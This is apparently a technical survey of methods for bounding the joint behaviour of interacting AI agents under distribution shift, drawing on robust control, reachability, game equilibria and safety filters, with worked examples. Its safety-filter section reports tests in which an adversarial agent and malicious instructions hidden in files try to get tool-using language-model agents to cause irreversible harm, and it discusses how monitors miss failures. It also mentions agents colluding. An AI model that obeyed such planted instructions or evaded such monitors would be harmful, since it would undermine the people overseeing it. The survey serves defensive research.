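# Bounding the joint behaviour of interacting deployed AI agents under distribution shift

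## The problem: agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly plans a step, acts through a tool and observes the result. When several agents act on the same system, such as a market, a power grid or a body of code, each agent's actions become part of the conditions the others face. Bounding their joint behaviour means proving a limit on what the whole group does, for instance that a price stays within a band or that an error shrinks towards zero. This is hard under distribution shift, which is any difference between the conditions in which an agent was trained or tested and those it meets in deployment. Other agents are a steady source of such differences.

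Most of the mathematics comes from two older fields, robust control and dynamic game theory. Robust control is the design of controllers that keep working when the model of the system is somewhat wrong. Control theorists mostly treat whatever they cannot control as noise or an adversary. Dynamic game theory instead studies several decision-makers, each with its own objective, acting repeatedly on a shared, changing state.

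### Many builders, one system

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies for the Australian government and found that few connect their agents on purpose. The agents still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Automation between companies often does not use language models. For example, retail pricing systems adjust their prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices, and Tesla's Autobidder bids into the electricity market for a large battery in South Australia.

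Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how any two agents are governed: by one organisation, by several organisations that share a framework, or by no authority. In the last two cases, no single party is likely to know every agent's policy, so a useful bound has to hold for a whole class of agents that a given agent might interact with.

Funders have begun to support research on this problem. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind announced a funding call of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences and other funders. The call, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, assumes a world with millions of agents from many deployers and describes work on the safety of individual models as insufficient. It also excludes toy games unless applicants can credibly show how the results would carry over to agents with language, tools and lasting memory.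 This is a fair challenge to control theory and game theory, whose cleanest theorems are about small systems of this kind.

### Three copies of a safe agent

Suppose a shared system has an error x, such as the gap between the load on a group of servers and its target. One agent acting alone reads x and subtracts 0.8x, which leaves 0.2x, and with repeated corrections the error soon disappears. If two identical agents read the same x at the same moment and each subtract 0.8x, they overshoot to −0.6x, but the error still shrinks. Three agents overshoot to −1.4x, so the error grows with each round of corrections.

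| Copies | Factor per step | Error at steps 0 to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 10, 2, 0.4, 0.08, 0.016 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 10, −6, 3.6, −2.16, 1.30 |
| 3 | −1.4 | 10, −14, 19.6, −27.4, 38.4 |

The third copy makes the system diverge though no agent changed. With N copies that each remove a fraction k of the error, the factor per step is 1 − kN, and the error shrinks only if kN lies between 0 and 2. (Gain conditions for networks extend this count to members that differ.)

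Testing one agent alone does not reveal this problem, and it can rank designs in the wrong order. An agent with k = 1 looks ideal alone because it removes the error in a single step, but two copies acting at the same time turn x into −x at every step, so the error never shrinks. Timing also matters. If the three original copies act in turn, each reading the error left by the previous one, they reduce it to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of its original size. The failure requires several agents to respond to the same reading, at the same time and in the same direction, which cannot happen when there is only one agent.

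Software usually runs as many copies. Reid and colleagues point out that many instances of one specification can all share the same flaw, unlike a workforce of independently minded employees. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) raises the worry that a vast number of seemingly diverse agents may run on a handful of models. Its historical example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it.

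Hammond and colleagues also provide the most widely used taxonomy of these failures, which distinguishes three modes by the agents' goals and the designer's intent. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between sellers in a market. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security.

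The three copies are an example of what Hammond and colleagues call destabilising dynamics. They treat the population of agents as a dynamical system, a set of equations for how quantities change over time. The quantities are the agents' actions and the state of the environment, plus the agents' policies if they learn. Such systems can settle in a bad state or, worse, amplify their own output through feedback loops, cycle without converging, become chaotic (so sensitive to the starting point that prediction fails), or switch abruptly to a different pattern after a small outside change, as the error does when a third copy arrives. Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaos in frontier AI systems when they wrote, and most of the work they cite concerns small abstract games.

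Some direct evidence comes from language models. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had copies of one model play a naming game. At each step, two randomly drawn agents each picked one of two words, and both gained points if the words matched. The researchers recorded the model's choice probabilities for every possible memory of past rounds, then used them to simulate populations far too large to run directly. Given the words "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent leaned towards "straight", and only groups of six or more favoured "gay". Above a threshold size, which ranged from two agents to about ten thousand depending on the model and the words, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. The setting is narrow (identical agents, two words, no tools), but within it, changing only the number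 of agents can change the outcome. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that the output of a group of models can also vary dramatically with the order in which they deliberate.

Agents can fail jointly without feedback between them. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models capabilities as items that unlock further items, sometimes only in combination. If one agent holds u₁, another holds u₂, and the two together unlock a forbidden f, then each agent passes its own safety check but the pair fails. For example, one agent might be able to read customer records and another to send outside email. The mathematics is deliberately minimal, and Spera concedes that security researchers have studied this kind of escalation for decades. Spera also found joint preconditions in 42.6% of 900 task records from public benchmarks, though this figure doesn't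 measure how often they lead to harm.

One could test the whole population instead. Reid and colleagues recommend this but list three obstacles: the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, the agents adapt to one another, and runs from the same starting state can end differently. A test also covers only the populations that the testers thought to assemble. For example, two copies of the error-correcting agent would have passed a test together.

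### A common model

Nearly every result in the field can be stated using only a shared state xₜ at time t, a policy πᵢ for each agent i, a disturbance wₜ, and a rule f that gives the next state.

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, a¹ₜ, …, aᴺₜ, wₜ), where aⁱₜ is the action that πᵢ selects

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that maps an agent's observations to its actions, such as "read x, subtract 0.8x". The nominal model is the reference description of the system, for example f with w set to zero. In the error-correction system, f gives xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − (a¹ₜ + … + aᴺₜ) + wₜ.

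A disturbance is any influence that the agent or designer under study does not choose, so what counts as one depends on who is being studied. For a platform that writes every agent's policy, only outside events are disturbances, but for a company with one agent on the platform, the other agents' actions are disturbances too.

In a Markov game, the next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the joint action, and each agent receives its own reward. Two delivery robots in a corridor are an example if their next positions depend on where they stand, which way each moves, and a chance of slipping. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses the textbook form, in which the game lasts a fixed number of steps and each policy depends only on the current state and the step number. Agents built on language models carry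 long histories, so whether they fit this form depends on how much of that history one can write into the state.

### Three sources of shift

The environment can change while every agent stays the same, for example when a sensor starts to read high or demand doubles. This is exogenous shift, and the model represents it as a disturbance of a new size or kind.

The policies of other agents can change. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, sets out what this does to a single agent. Hold everyone else's policy fixed, and agent i faces an ordinary one-agent problem whose transition rule averages over what the others do:

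Pᵢ(x′ | x, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | x) · P(x′ | x, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here P gives the probability of the next state x′, the subscript −i means "everyone except i", and the sum runs over all combinations of the others' actions. The formula includes the others' policies, so if those policies change, agent i's transition rule changes even though the physical rule P does not. The first error-correcting agent faces x′ = x − a when alone, but x′ = −0.6x − a once two copies join. Hammond and colleagues note that single-agent methods often ignore this kind of shift or model it as if it came from outside.

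Finally, deployment can change the data. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, give the example of an election forecast that alters turnout and therefore the result it was meant to predict. "Train-test-deploy gap" is their name for the difference between an agent's performance on historical data and on data shaped by responses to the agent. They also argue that the harder a policy exploits past regularities, the faster others adapt and the sooner those regularities disappear. Their case rests more on reasoning and scenarios, such as rival reservation systems that make phantom bookings, than on measurement.

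Such a shift can also help. When two copies each subtract 0.8x, the error moves by 1.6x in both sets of logs. A developer who credits the whole movement to one agent will conclude that its actions are twice as strong as they are and retrain it to subtract 0.5x. If both developers do this, the error vanishes in one step. But with four agents running the new policy, the error would alternate between x and −x indefinitely.

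The second and third kinds of shift are both endogenous, meaning they arise from the agents' deployment and their reactions to one another. They overlap, since a competitor that retrains in response to a new agent changes both its own policy and every agent's data.

### What a full guarantee contains

A guarantee about a population has to name the disturbances and the joint behaviours it covers. In full it reads: for every starting state x₀ in a set X₀, every joint behaviour π in a class Π, every sequence of disturbances drawn from a set W, and every time t, the state xₜ stays within a set S of acceptable states. In symbols,

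∀ x₀ ∈ X₀, ∀ π ∈ Π, ∀ (w₀, w₁, …) with every wₜ ∈ W, ∀ t ≥ 0: xₜ ∈ S

For the error-correction system, let W contain every disturbance of size at most 0.1. Let Π contain every case in which exactly two agents act at once and each subtracts a fraction of x between 0.2 and 0.8. The fractions may differ between the agents and may change at every step. Let X₀ and S both be the set of errors of size at most 0.25. The two fractions add up to between 0.4 and 1.6, so at most 0.6 of the error's size remains after both agents act. From any state in S, the next error therefore has size at most 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.25, so the state never leaves S, whichever fractions in this range the agents use.

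If a third agent were added, this theorem would still be true but would no longer apply, because Π contains no such case. Somebody therefore has to enforce or monitor membership of Π and W.

A single bound that covers every behaviour is a much stronger guarantee than a separate bound for each one. If we widen Π so that each fraction can be any positive number up to 0.8, the error is still bounded for every fixed pair of fractions, but no single bound holds for all pairs. For example, two agents that each subtract 0.01x allow the error to build up to 5, and two that each subtract 0.001x allow it to build up to 50.

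When the disturbance is random, W usually becomes an ambiguity set, a collection of probability distributions within a given distance of a reference distribution. Two distances are common. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) defines total-variation distance as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If one forecast gives rain a 20% chance and another gives it 30%, and the only outcomes are rain and no rain, the distance is 0.1. *First-order Methods for Variational Inequality Problems with Semi-Infinite Constraints* (2026) uses the transport formulation of Wasserstein distance, which is the minimum total cost of moving probability from one distribution until it matches the other. The Wasserstein distance between a delay that is always 10 milliseconds and one that is always 11 is 1 millisecond.

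The choice between total-variation and Wasserstein distance determines which changes a guarantee covers. Two different fixed delays have a total-variation distance of 1, the maximum, because they never coincide. A 1% chance that a 10-millisecond delay becomes 10,000 milliseconds is only 0.01 away in total variation, but about 100 milliseconds away in Wasserstein distance. A small total-variation set therefore includes rare catastrophes but can exclude the frequent small errors that a small Wasserstein set includes.

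The class Π can be a list of permitted policies, as above, or it can rest on an assumption about incentives. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, which the agents carry out independently, such that no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Two drivers who both keep to the left are in one. Writing Vᵢ(π) for agent i's expected total reward, Chen and colleagues express the condition as

Vᵢ(π) = max over π′ᵢ of Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ), for every agent i and every starting state

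A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) does not require agents to act independently. It is a distribution over joint actions, as if a mediator drew one and told each agent its part. No agent can gain by committing in advance to ignore its recommended action. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two players of rock-paper-scissors always receive the same random recommendation. Both earn zero by following it, and a player who decided beforehand to play rock every time would also earn zero on average. The concept is weak because a player who could switch after hearing "rock" would choose paper and win.

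Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, as Chen and colleagues note, but some CCE are not Nash equilibria. A bound that holds for all CCE therefore covers more behaviour than one that holds only for Nash equilibria. It is also often easier to compute, since finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general unless the agents' interests are directly opposed. Either bound applies only if the deployed agents are at or near an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues measure nearness by the most that any agent could gain by deviating alone.

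### Five kinds of bound

The region |x| ≤ 0.25 in the guarantee above is an invariant set, meaning that once the system is inside, it stays there under any allowed disturbance. For a single agent that subtracts 0.8x, the corresponding region is |x| ≤ 0.125. For three copies of that agent, no bounded invariant set exists. Invariance suits hard limits, such as a voltage range or a spending cap.

A worst-case cost limits an accumulated total. If the two 0.8x agents start at zero and incur a cost of |x| at each step, their total over 100 steps stays below 25 under every allowed disturbance. Such a limit generally does little to constrain any one moment, because a brief large excursion can fit within the same total as a long small one.

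Engineers who cannot say in advance how large the disturbances will be often prefer to express the bound as a gain, the factor by which a subsystem can amplify a disturbance or another agent's influence. Starting from zero, the largest error is at most 1.25 times the largest disturbance with one agent and 2.5 times with two, but with three agents no finite factor exists. Because the system is linear, doubling the disturbance doubles the bound for one or two agents.

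When a disturbance has no firm maximum, the best available guarantee may be a bound on the probability of violation. Suppose the chance that |w| exceeds 0.1 is at most 0.001 at each step. If the two agents start inside the invariant set, the probability that they leave it within 100 steps is at most 100 × 0.001, or 10%. Over 1,000 steps the bound reaches 100% and is uninformative, so such a bound means little without its time horizon.

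Regret is the gap between an agent's accumulated cost and that of the best fixed policy, in hindsight, from a comparison class. If an agent paid 30 over ten rounds, and always buying from the best single supplier would have cost 24, its regret is 6. Regret is an appealing measure because an agent can keep it low without a model of the other agents. It is also linked to equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán derives that in repeated games with fixed actions as the comparison class, if every agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the record of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

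Low regret does not keep the shared state within limits, however. Suppose a fourth agent does nothing while the other three each subtract 0.8x, so the error grows by 40% at every step. The fourth agent's loss at each step is |x|. If it had instead subtracted any fixed fraction of x between 0 and 1, the error would have grown at least as fast. Doing nothing was therefore the best policy in that class, and the agent's regret is zero.

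## Worst-case control: planning against a known set of disturbances

Robust control treats design as a game. The designer picks a control policy, and an imaginary adversary then picks the most damaging disturbance from a disturbance set, which contains every disturbance the guarantee has to cover. If the policy keeps the system within limits under that disturbance, it does so under all the others in the set. The designer doesn't need to know how likely each disturbance is or what anyone's motives are, but does need to know the set in advance.

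### A hard limit on the error

Suppose the agents in the error-correction system together remove a fraction k of the error at each step, and no disturbance is larger than a number W:

x′ = (1 − k)x + w, with |w| ≤ W

The next error has size at most |1 − k||x| + W. An interval |x| ≤ r is therefore invariant if |1 − k|r + W ≤ r, and the smallest r that satisfies this is

r = W / (1 − |1 − k|), provided that k lies between 0 and 2

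No smaller interval works. From the edge of a smaller one, the adversary can push in the direction the error is already heading and drive it out. For W = 0.1 the limits are:

| Fraction removed, k | Share left, \|1 − k\| | Limit on \|x\| |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2.4 | 1.4 | none |

An error that starts outside the interval moves toward it. Subtracting r from both sides of the inequality gives |x′| − r ≤ |1 − k|(|x| − r), so each step multiplies the excess by at most |1 − k|. With k = 0.8, an error of 10 comes within 0.01 of the interval in five steps.

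Removing the whole error each time gives the tightest limit any policy can achieve, because the disturbance arrives after the agent has acted. But this calculation assumes there is no penalty for making corrections.

### H-infinity control

H-infinity control, named after the mathematical norm that it minimises, charges for corrections as well as errors. It also drops the firm maximum on each disturbance and measures disturbances by their energy, the sum of their squares. Take the system x′ = x + u + w, where u is the agent's correction, with a cost of x² + u² at each step. Starting from zero error, a policy achieves attenuation level γ if, for every sequence of disturbances,

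total cost ≤ γ² × (w₀² + w₁² + …)

Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros (2022), in *On the Regret of H∞ Control*, set out the standard way to find such a policy. The agent minimises, and the adversary maximises, the total cost minus γ² times the disturbance energy, so the adversary is penalised by γ² for each unit of energy it uses. A solution is a saddle point, a pair of policies where neither side gains by changing only its own.

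One solves the game backwards. Suppose that an error x′ at the next step leads to a total future cost of M(x′)². One step earlier the future cost has the same form, with M replaced by

1 + M / (1 + (1 − γ⁻²)M)

This is the Riccati equation for the example. Larger systems use the same recursion with matrices in place of numbers. The formula is valid only while M stays below γ². A push of size w adds Mw² to the future cost, and a penalty of γ²w² is subtracted from the adversary's score, so if M exceeds γ², the adversary always gains by pushing harder and the cost has no upper limit. For example, if γ = 1.2, then γ² is 1.44. Starting from M = 1, one application of the formula gives 1.77, which is above 1.44, so the game has no finite value over two or more steps.

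For larger γ, M converges as the horizon grows. Setting the old and new values equal gives the limit M = (1 + √(1 + 4/c))/2, where c = 1 − γ⁻². The agent's best policy is then to remove a fraction k = M − 1 of the error, where k is called the feedback gain.

| γ | M | Fraction removed, k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ∞ (disturbances ignored) | 1.618 | 0.618 |
| 2 | 1.758 | 0.758 |
| 1.5 | 1.932 | 0.932 |
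| √2 | 2 | 1 |

At γ = √2, M equals γ², so the condition M < γ² fails and √2 is the smallest level that any policy can reach. The policy with k = 1 reaches it. Its next error is w, which adds w² as an error and another w² for the correction, or 2w² in total. The policy with k = 0.618 does worse against a steady disturbance, because the error settles at w/0.618 and the total approaches 3.62w² per step.

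The more robust policy, k = 1, tolerates fewer copies of itself. Three agents with k = 0.618 together remove 1.85 times the error, which is below the limit of 2, so the error still shrinks. Two agents with k = 1, as noted earlier, never shrink it. Robustness is always relative to a set of disturbances, and the set here contains outside shocks. H-infinity control therefore gives no guarantee about a second agent, whose correction is a reaction to x with no energy limit fixed in advance.

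The Riccati equation also depends on linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Without them, one has to solve the Isaacs equation, the general equation for games of this kind. Lee and Lee (2025) call it extremely difficult to solve directly. In *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, they instead trained two neural networks against each other, one flying a simulated quadrotor and the other choosing the disturbances. The resulting controller had lower costs under severe disturbances than several standard learning methods. However, their inequality for the attenuation level holds for the disturbances the trained adversary produces, and a better adversary might violate it.

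### States from which safety is still possible

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability again uses hard limits, this time for general nonlinear systems. It works backwards from failures to find every state from which the adversary can force one, whatever the controller does. The remaining states form the safe set. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, where one is the controller and the other is the disturbance.

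The three copies from the previous section, which together turn x into −1.4x, provide a smaller example. Add a supervising agent that can shift the error by at most 1 per step, let outside disturbances shift it by at most 0.1, and call any error above 10 a failure:

x′ = −1.4x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.1

When the error is large, the supervisor's best move still lets the adversary bring the next error to 1.4|x| − 0.9. The adversary can therefore force a failure in one step from any error above 7.79, within two steps from any above 6.20, and within three from any above 5.07. As the number of steps grows, the threshold falls toward 2.25. At or below 2.25, the supervisor can keep the system safe forever. At 2.3, the adversary can still force a failure, but it needs 15 steps. A monitor that looked only one step ahead would raise no alarm until the error passed 7.79.

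The general method uses a margin ℓ(x), which is negative exactly when x is a failure (here 10 − |x|). The value V(x) is the smallest margin that the system ever reaches when both sides play as well as they can. It satisfies a discrete form of the Isaacs equation:

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

The safe set contains the states where V is at least zero, and the maximising u gives a policy that stays inside it. The order of the maximum and minimum lets the adversary see the controller's move before choosing its own. Bansal and colleagues explain that real disturbances need not react to the controller. The guarantee has to cover every disturbance that could occur, including whichever one happens to be worst for the controller's choice.

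V is hard to compute because the traditional method stores it on a grid of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 grid points and a system with six needs a trillion. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the practical limit at about five variables. Three vehicles, each described by position and speed, have six. Chen and Tomlin avoid the limit by solving small subsystems separately and combining the answers exactly, but this requires subsystems that don't influence one another, a condition that interacting agents don't meet.

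Neural networks can handle more variables by approximating V. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) builds on one such method, DeepReach, and tries to restore a formal guarantee to the learned V. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) draws on another approach, which learns V through trial and error, using reinforcement learning. This approach discounts the future, so it solves a slightly different problem from the original.

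### People and software as the disturbance

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposes using the same game for interaction between people and AI. The AI system is the controller, and an imaginary adversary chooses the person's responses. In the paper's example, a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. Telling the child to take a bowl does no immediate harm, but the child may then put a metal bowl in the microwave. A safe reply would specify a microwave-safe bowl.

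The real state includes the person's beliefs, which the AI cannot observe, so Bajcsy and Fisac define the game on the AI's internal representation of the interaction. For each such state, the designer specifies a disturbance set, which contains the human responses to allow for. This set can include everything a person could do, or leave out reckless behaviour such as knowingly taking a harmful action.

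Bajcsy and Fisac propose a safety filter with three parts. The first is a fallback policy whose only objective is to avoid failure. The second is a monitor that checks whether the fallback could still succeed after the AI's proposed action. If it could not, the third part, an intervention rule, replaces the action, for example with the fallback's choice. Their theorem is that if the interaction starts in a state that passes the monitor's check, it never reaches a failure, whatever the AI's ordinary policy is and whatever the person does within the allowed set.

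The theorem depends on the monitor predicting correctly, and it covers only failures the AI can recognise. A chatbot, for example, may never detect that one of its messages hurt the reader. The paper's only evidence from a language model is an anecdote in which GPT-4, when asked, spotted the danger in the popcorn conversation. Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned filters to support only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, so rare catastrophes would remain possible.

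*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland, Bajcsy, Fisac and colleagues, 2025) built filters of this type for language-model agents. The team fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the simulated consequences of its actions. When the model steered a simulated car from text descriptions, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A filter with direct access to the true state still failed in 13.2%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, failed in 59.4%.

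Looking beyond the next action made a measurable difference. Pandya and colleagues trained a second monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause a failure. Pairing it with a good recovery policy barely improved the rate of safe arrivals, because the monitor often raised the alarm too late for recovery. In another test, the filter advised a simulated driver, played by a second language model. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, but the drop was smaller, from 67.8% to 57.1%, when the driver listened only to advice that seemed urgent. On a shopping task with a budget, the filter succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, the same as an unmodified GPT-4o.

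These filters do not provide a worst-case guarantee, because their equations average over possible outcomes rather than assuming an adversary chooses the person's responses. The monitor also often predicted that the fallback could recover when it could not.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, come closer to a guarantee by simplifying the state. They reduce an agent's entire transcript to a few true-or-false facts, such as "holds write capability", and its actions to a short list of tool calls. From logs, they estimate how likely each call is to lead to each new combination of facts, and around each estimate they build a set of probabilities consistent with the data. With 4,000 observations of each of 100 state-action pairs, two possible outcomes and 95% confidence overall, their formula allows an error of about 0.03 in each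 probability.

A backward calculation then uses the worst probabilities in these sets and the worst permitted tool call at every step to find an upper limit on the chance of irreversible harm within a fixed number of steps. If the limit is too high, the method forbids calls until the limit is low enough. The call that halts the agent and hands control to a human is always permitted. Because the calculation is based on the worst choice of calls, the limit holds for any language model behind the filter.

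The logs from a simulated file system came from a well-behaved agent and contained no disasters. A filter that treated the estimated probabilities as exact gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero, and an adversarial agent caused harm every time. The robust filter stopped that agent while forbidding only 4.2% of the state-action pairs. Baheri and Wei then ran seven controllers behind the robust filter, six of them based on small Qwen2.5 language models, and hid malicious instructions in a file in about a quarter of the episodes. No unsafe outcome occurred in 1,050 episodes. Without the filter, the hidden instructions succeeded against the largest model in 31 of 39 attempts.

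The limit holds only if the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past and the environment responds the same way over time and to every controller. Other agents that learn or retrain can break both conditions. Baheri and Wei allow for some violation. If the true probabilities vary with history by at most η (summed over outcomes), the limit rises by at most Tη/2 over T steps. For ten steps and a 5% risk budget, η must be below 0.01 even if every other source of risk is zero. Their statistical test can show that the facts are inadequate but cannot prove that they are sufficient.

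### Several agents facing one disturbance

The discussion so far has assumed one controller. When several agents with their own objectives face the same outside disturbance, each can plan for the worst case while expecting the others to do the same. In a Nash/worst-case equilibrium, each agent's strategy is the best response to the other agents' strategies and to the disturbance that would be worst for its own objective. *A Game Approach to Multi-dimensional Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (Jond and Yıldız, 2024) uses this equilibrium with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

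Each agent sets its own penalty on disturbance energy, which plays the role of γ² above. A high penalty means that the agent expects mild disturbances. Each agent also gets its own adversary, so a game with N agents becomes one with 2N players. If a certain Riccati equation has a solution over the whole time horizon, the game has exactly one equilibrium for every starting state. Jond and Yıldız applied this result to a simulated network of five people who influence one another's opinions on two topics.

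A single round of error correction illustrates the equilibrium. Agent i's cost is the square of its correction, uᵢ², plus the square of the next error, minus γ² = 2 times the disturbance energy. If s is the error left after all agents have acted, the worst disturbance doubles it to 2s, and the agent's cost becomes uᵢ² + 2s² once the disturbance term is subtracted. The best correction is uᵢ = −2s.

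- One agent alone removes 2/3 of the error.
- Two agents in equilibrium remove 2/5 each and leave 1/5.
- Three agents in equilibrium remove 2/7 each and leave 1/7.

If three agents each acted as if alone, together they would remove twice the error and turn x into −x. At equilibrium they never overshoot, however many there are, because each one accounts for the others' corrections. Agents can also differ in how cautious they are. If one of two agents assumes no disturbance and the other still uses γ² = 2, the first removes 1/4 of the error and the second, more cautious agent removes 1/2.

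For their equilibrium, Jond and Yıldız assume that the agents know one another's cost functions, but firms that deploy competing agents rarely have this information. Each agent also prepares for its own worst disturbance, although only one disturbance will occur. The method guards only against outside events. A later section covers *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), which extends robustness to deviations by the other agents.

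In very large populations, agents need to know less. A mean-field game is one in which each agent responds to the population's average state and has little individual influence on it. Huang and Huang (2017), in *Robust Mean Field Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Games with Unknown L²-Disturbance*, add an unknown disturbance that affects everyone, such as a change in interest rates or taxes. Each agent's state follows

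dxᵢ = (Axᵢ + Buᵢ + Gx̄ + f)dt + D dWᵢ

where x̄ is the population average, f is the common disturbance, and Wᵢ is random noise that is independent across agents. The capital letters A, B, G and D are fixed numbers or matrices. Each agent's worst-case cost is the highest cost that any f could cause, minus a penalty for the size of f.

As the population grows, the independent noise cancels out of the average, so an agent can calculate in advance how the average will move and needs to observe only its own state. Huang and Huang prove that the resulting policies form a robust ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can lower its worst-case cost by more than ε by changing its policy alone. The bound on ε has two terms. One is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, and the other depends on the gap between the agents' actual average starting state and the one assumed in the calculation.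 If that gap is zero, a hundredfold increase in the population makes the bound ten times smaller.

Adding agents makes this system easier to handle because the mean-field model divides each agent's influence on the others by N. In the error-correction system, all the corrections add up in full, so adding copies made it unstable. A mean-field bound therefore suits small traders in a large market better than a dozen agents that can all edit the same file.

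The analysis also assumes that all agents have the same dynamics and costs, and that their noise is independent. If the noise of every pair of agents had a correlation of 0.1, as might happen with agents built on one model, the standard deviation of the average noise would never fall below about 32% of a single agent's, however large the population. The penalty must also be strong enough to keep the worst case finite. In one of Huang and Huang's examples, where the average tends to grow by itself, this condition holds only for horizons shorter than about 2.75 units of time. In another, where the average tends to decay, it holds for any horizon. The bound ε limits what an agent could gain by deviating, but it does not limit the state itself.

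### Is worst-case design too cautious?

Critics object that worst-case design sacrifices everyday performance to prepare for rare disturbances. In the H-infinity example, whether the robust policy (k = 1) is too cautious depends on which disturbances occur. If they are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, its average cost per step is 2, which is 24% higher than the 1.62 for k = 0.618. Under a steady push of size 1, its average cost is also 2, which is 45% lower than the 3.62 for k = 0.618.

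Regret makes this comparison more general. Karapetyan and colleagues compared the H-infinity controller with an ideal one that knows every future disturbance. They proved that the extra cost is at most

k₁d + k₂d²

where d measures the distance between the actual disturbance and the worst case that the controller planned for, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. If the worst case occurs, the regret is zero. They also studied a controller that trusts a forecast of the disturbance. Its regret is at most a constant times the square of the forecast error, and when that error equals d, its bound is strictly lower than the H-infinity one.

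This supports the critics where good forecasts exist. But both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the forecaster does better in any particular case. The two distances may also differ in practice. When a new kind of agent enters a market, a forecast based on the old market may be very wrong, while the worst case the robust controller planned for may be fairly close.

Another reply is to limit the adversary with data. *Distributional Robustness in Minimax Linear Quadratic Control with Wasserstein Distance* (Kim and Yang, 2021) lets the adversary choose a probability distribution for the disturbance and penalizes it by λ times the squared Wasserstein distance from the distribution seen in past data. As λ grows, the solution approaches ordinary control designed for the distribution in the data. For the scalar example, the Riccati equation is the same as the H-infinity one with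 λ in place of γ², so the policies again range from k = 0.618 to k = 1. The advantage is that the designer can choose λ from an explicit statement of how wrong the data might be.

Suppose that past disturbances had mean 0 and variance 1, and that the true distribution lies within a Wasserstein distance of 0.1. This would allow, for example, the standard deviation to rise from 1 to 1.1. Kim and Yang's bound on the average cost is lowest at about λ = 19.5, which gives k = 0.64 and guarantees an average cost below 1.99. If the true distribution matches the past data exactly, this policy's cost is only about 0.1% higher than that of the policy designed for that distribution alone. However, it gives little protection against larger shifts, since a constant disturbance of size 1 would still result in a cost of 3.43 per step.

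Safety filters limit excess caution differently, by leaving the ordinary policy alone until safety is at stake. Bajcsy and Fisac accept that an AI that always followed its safety policy would probably be too cautious to be useful. In Baheri and Wei's file system, the robust filter left a competent agent's success rate at 99%. On a grid where they could calculate the true risk, however, the filter certified a risk of at most 7.2% when the actual worst-case risk was 0.9%, and it forbade about half of the available state-action pairs. That share would have been about a quarter if the method could use all of its data, so much of the excess caution came from the statistics.

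All of these replies reduce caution by assuming more about the disturbance, and other agents can make those assumptions false. Four copies of the k = 0.64 policy would together subtract 2.56 times the error, which would make it grow, even if the data behind each copy were accurate when its designer collected them. The designer could enlarge the disturbance set to include the other copies, but would need to know roughly how many there are and how strongly they react. Methods for disturbances of unknown size try to relax that requirement.

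## Bounding a network from the properties of its members

A designer who knows how strongly each agent reacts to the others can often bound the group's joint behaviour without analysing the group as one large system. The designer first makes a separate estimate for each agent, treating the other agents as outside disturbances, and then tests whether these estimates combine into a bound on the whole group.

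### One estimate per agent

Input-to-state stability (ISS) means that a system's error dies away when nothing disturbs it, and otherwise stays within a limit that depends on the size of the disturbance. In symbols,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + ϱ(largest |u|)

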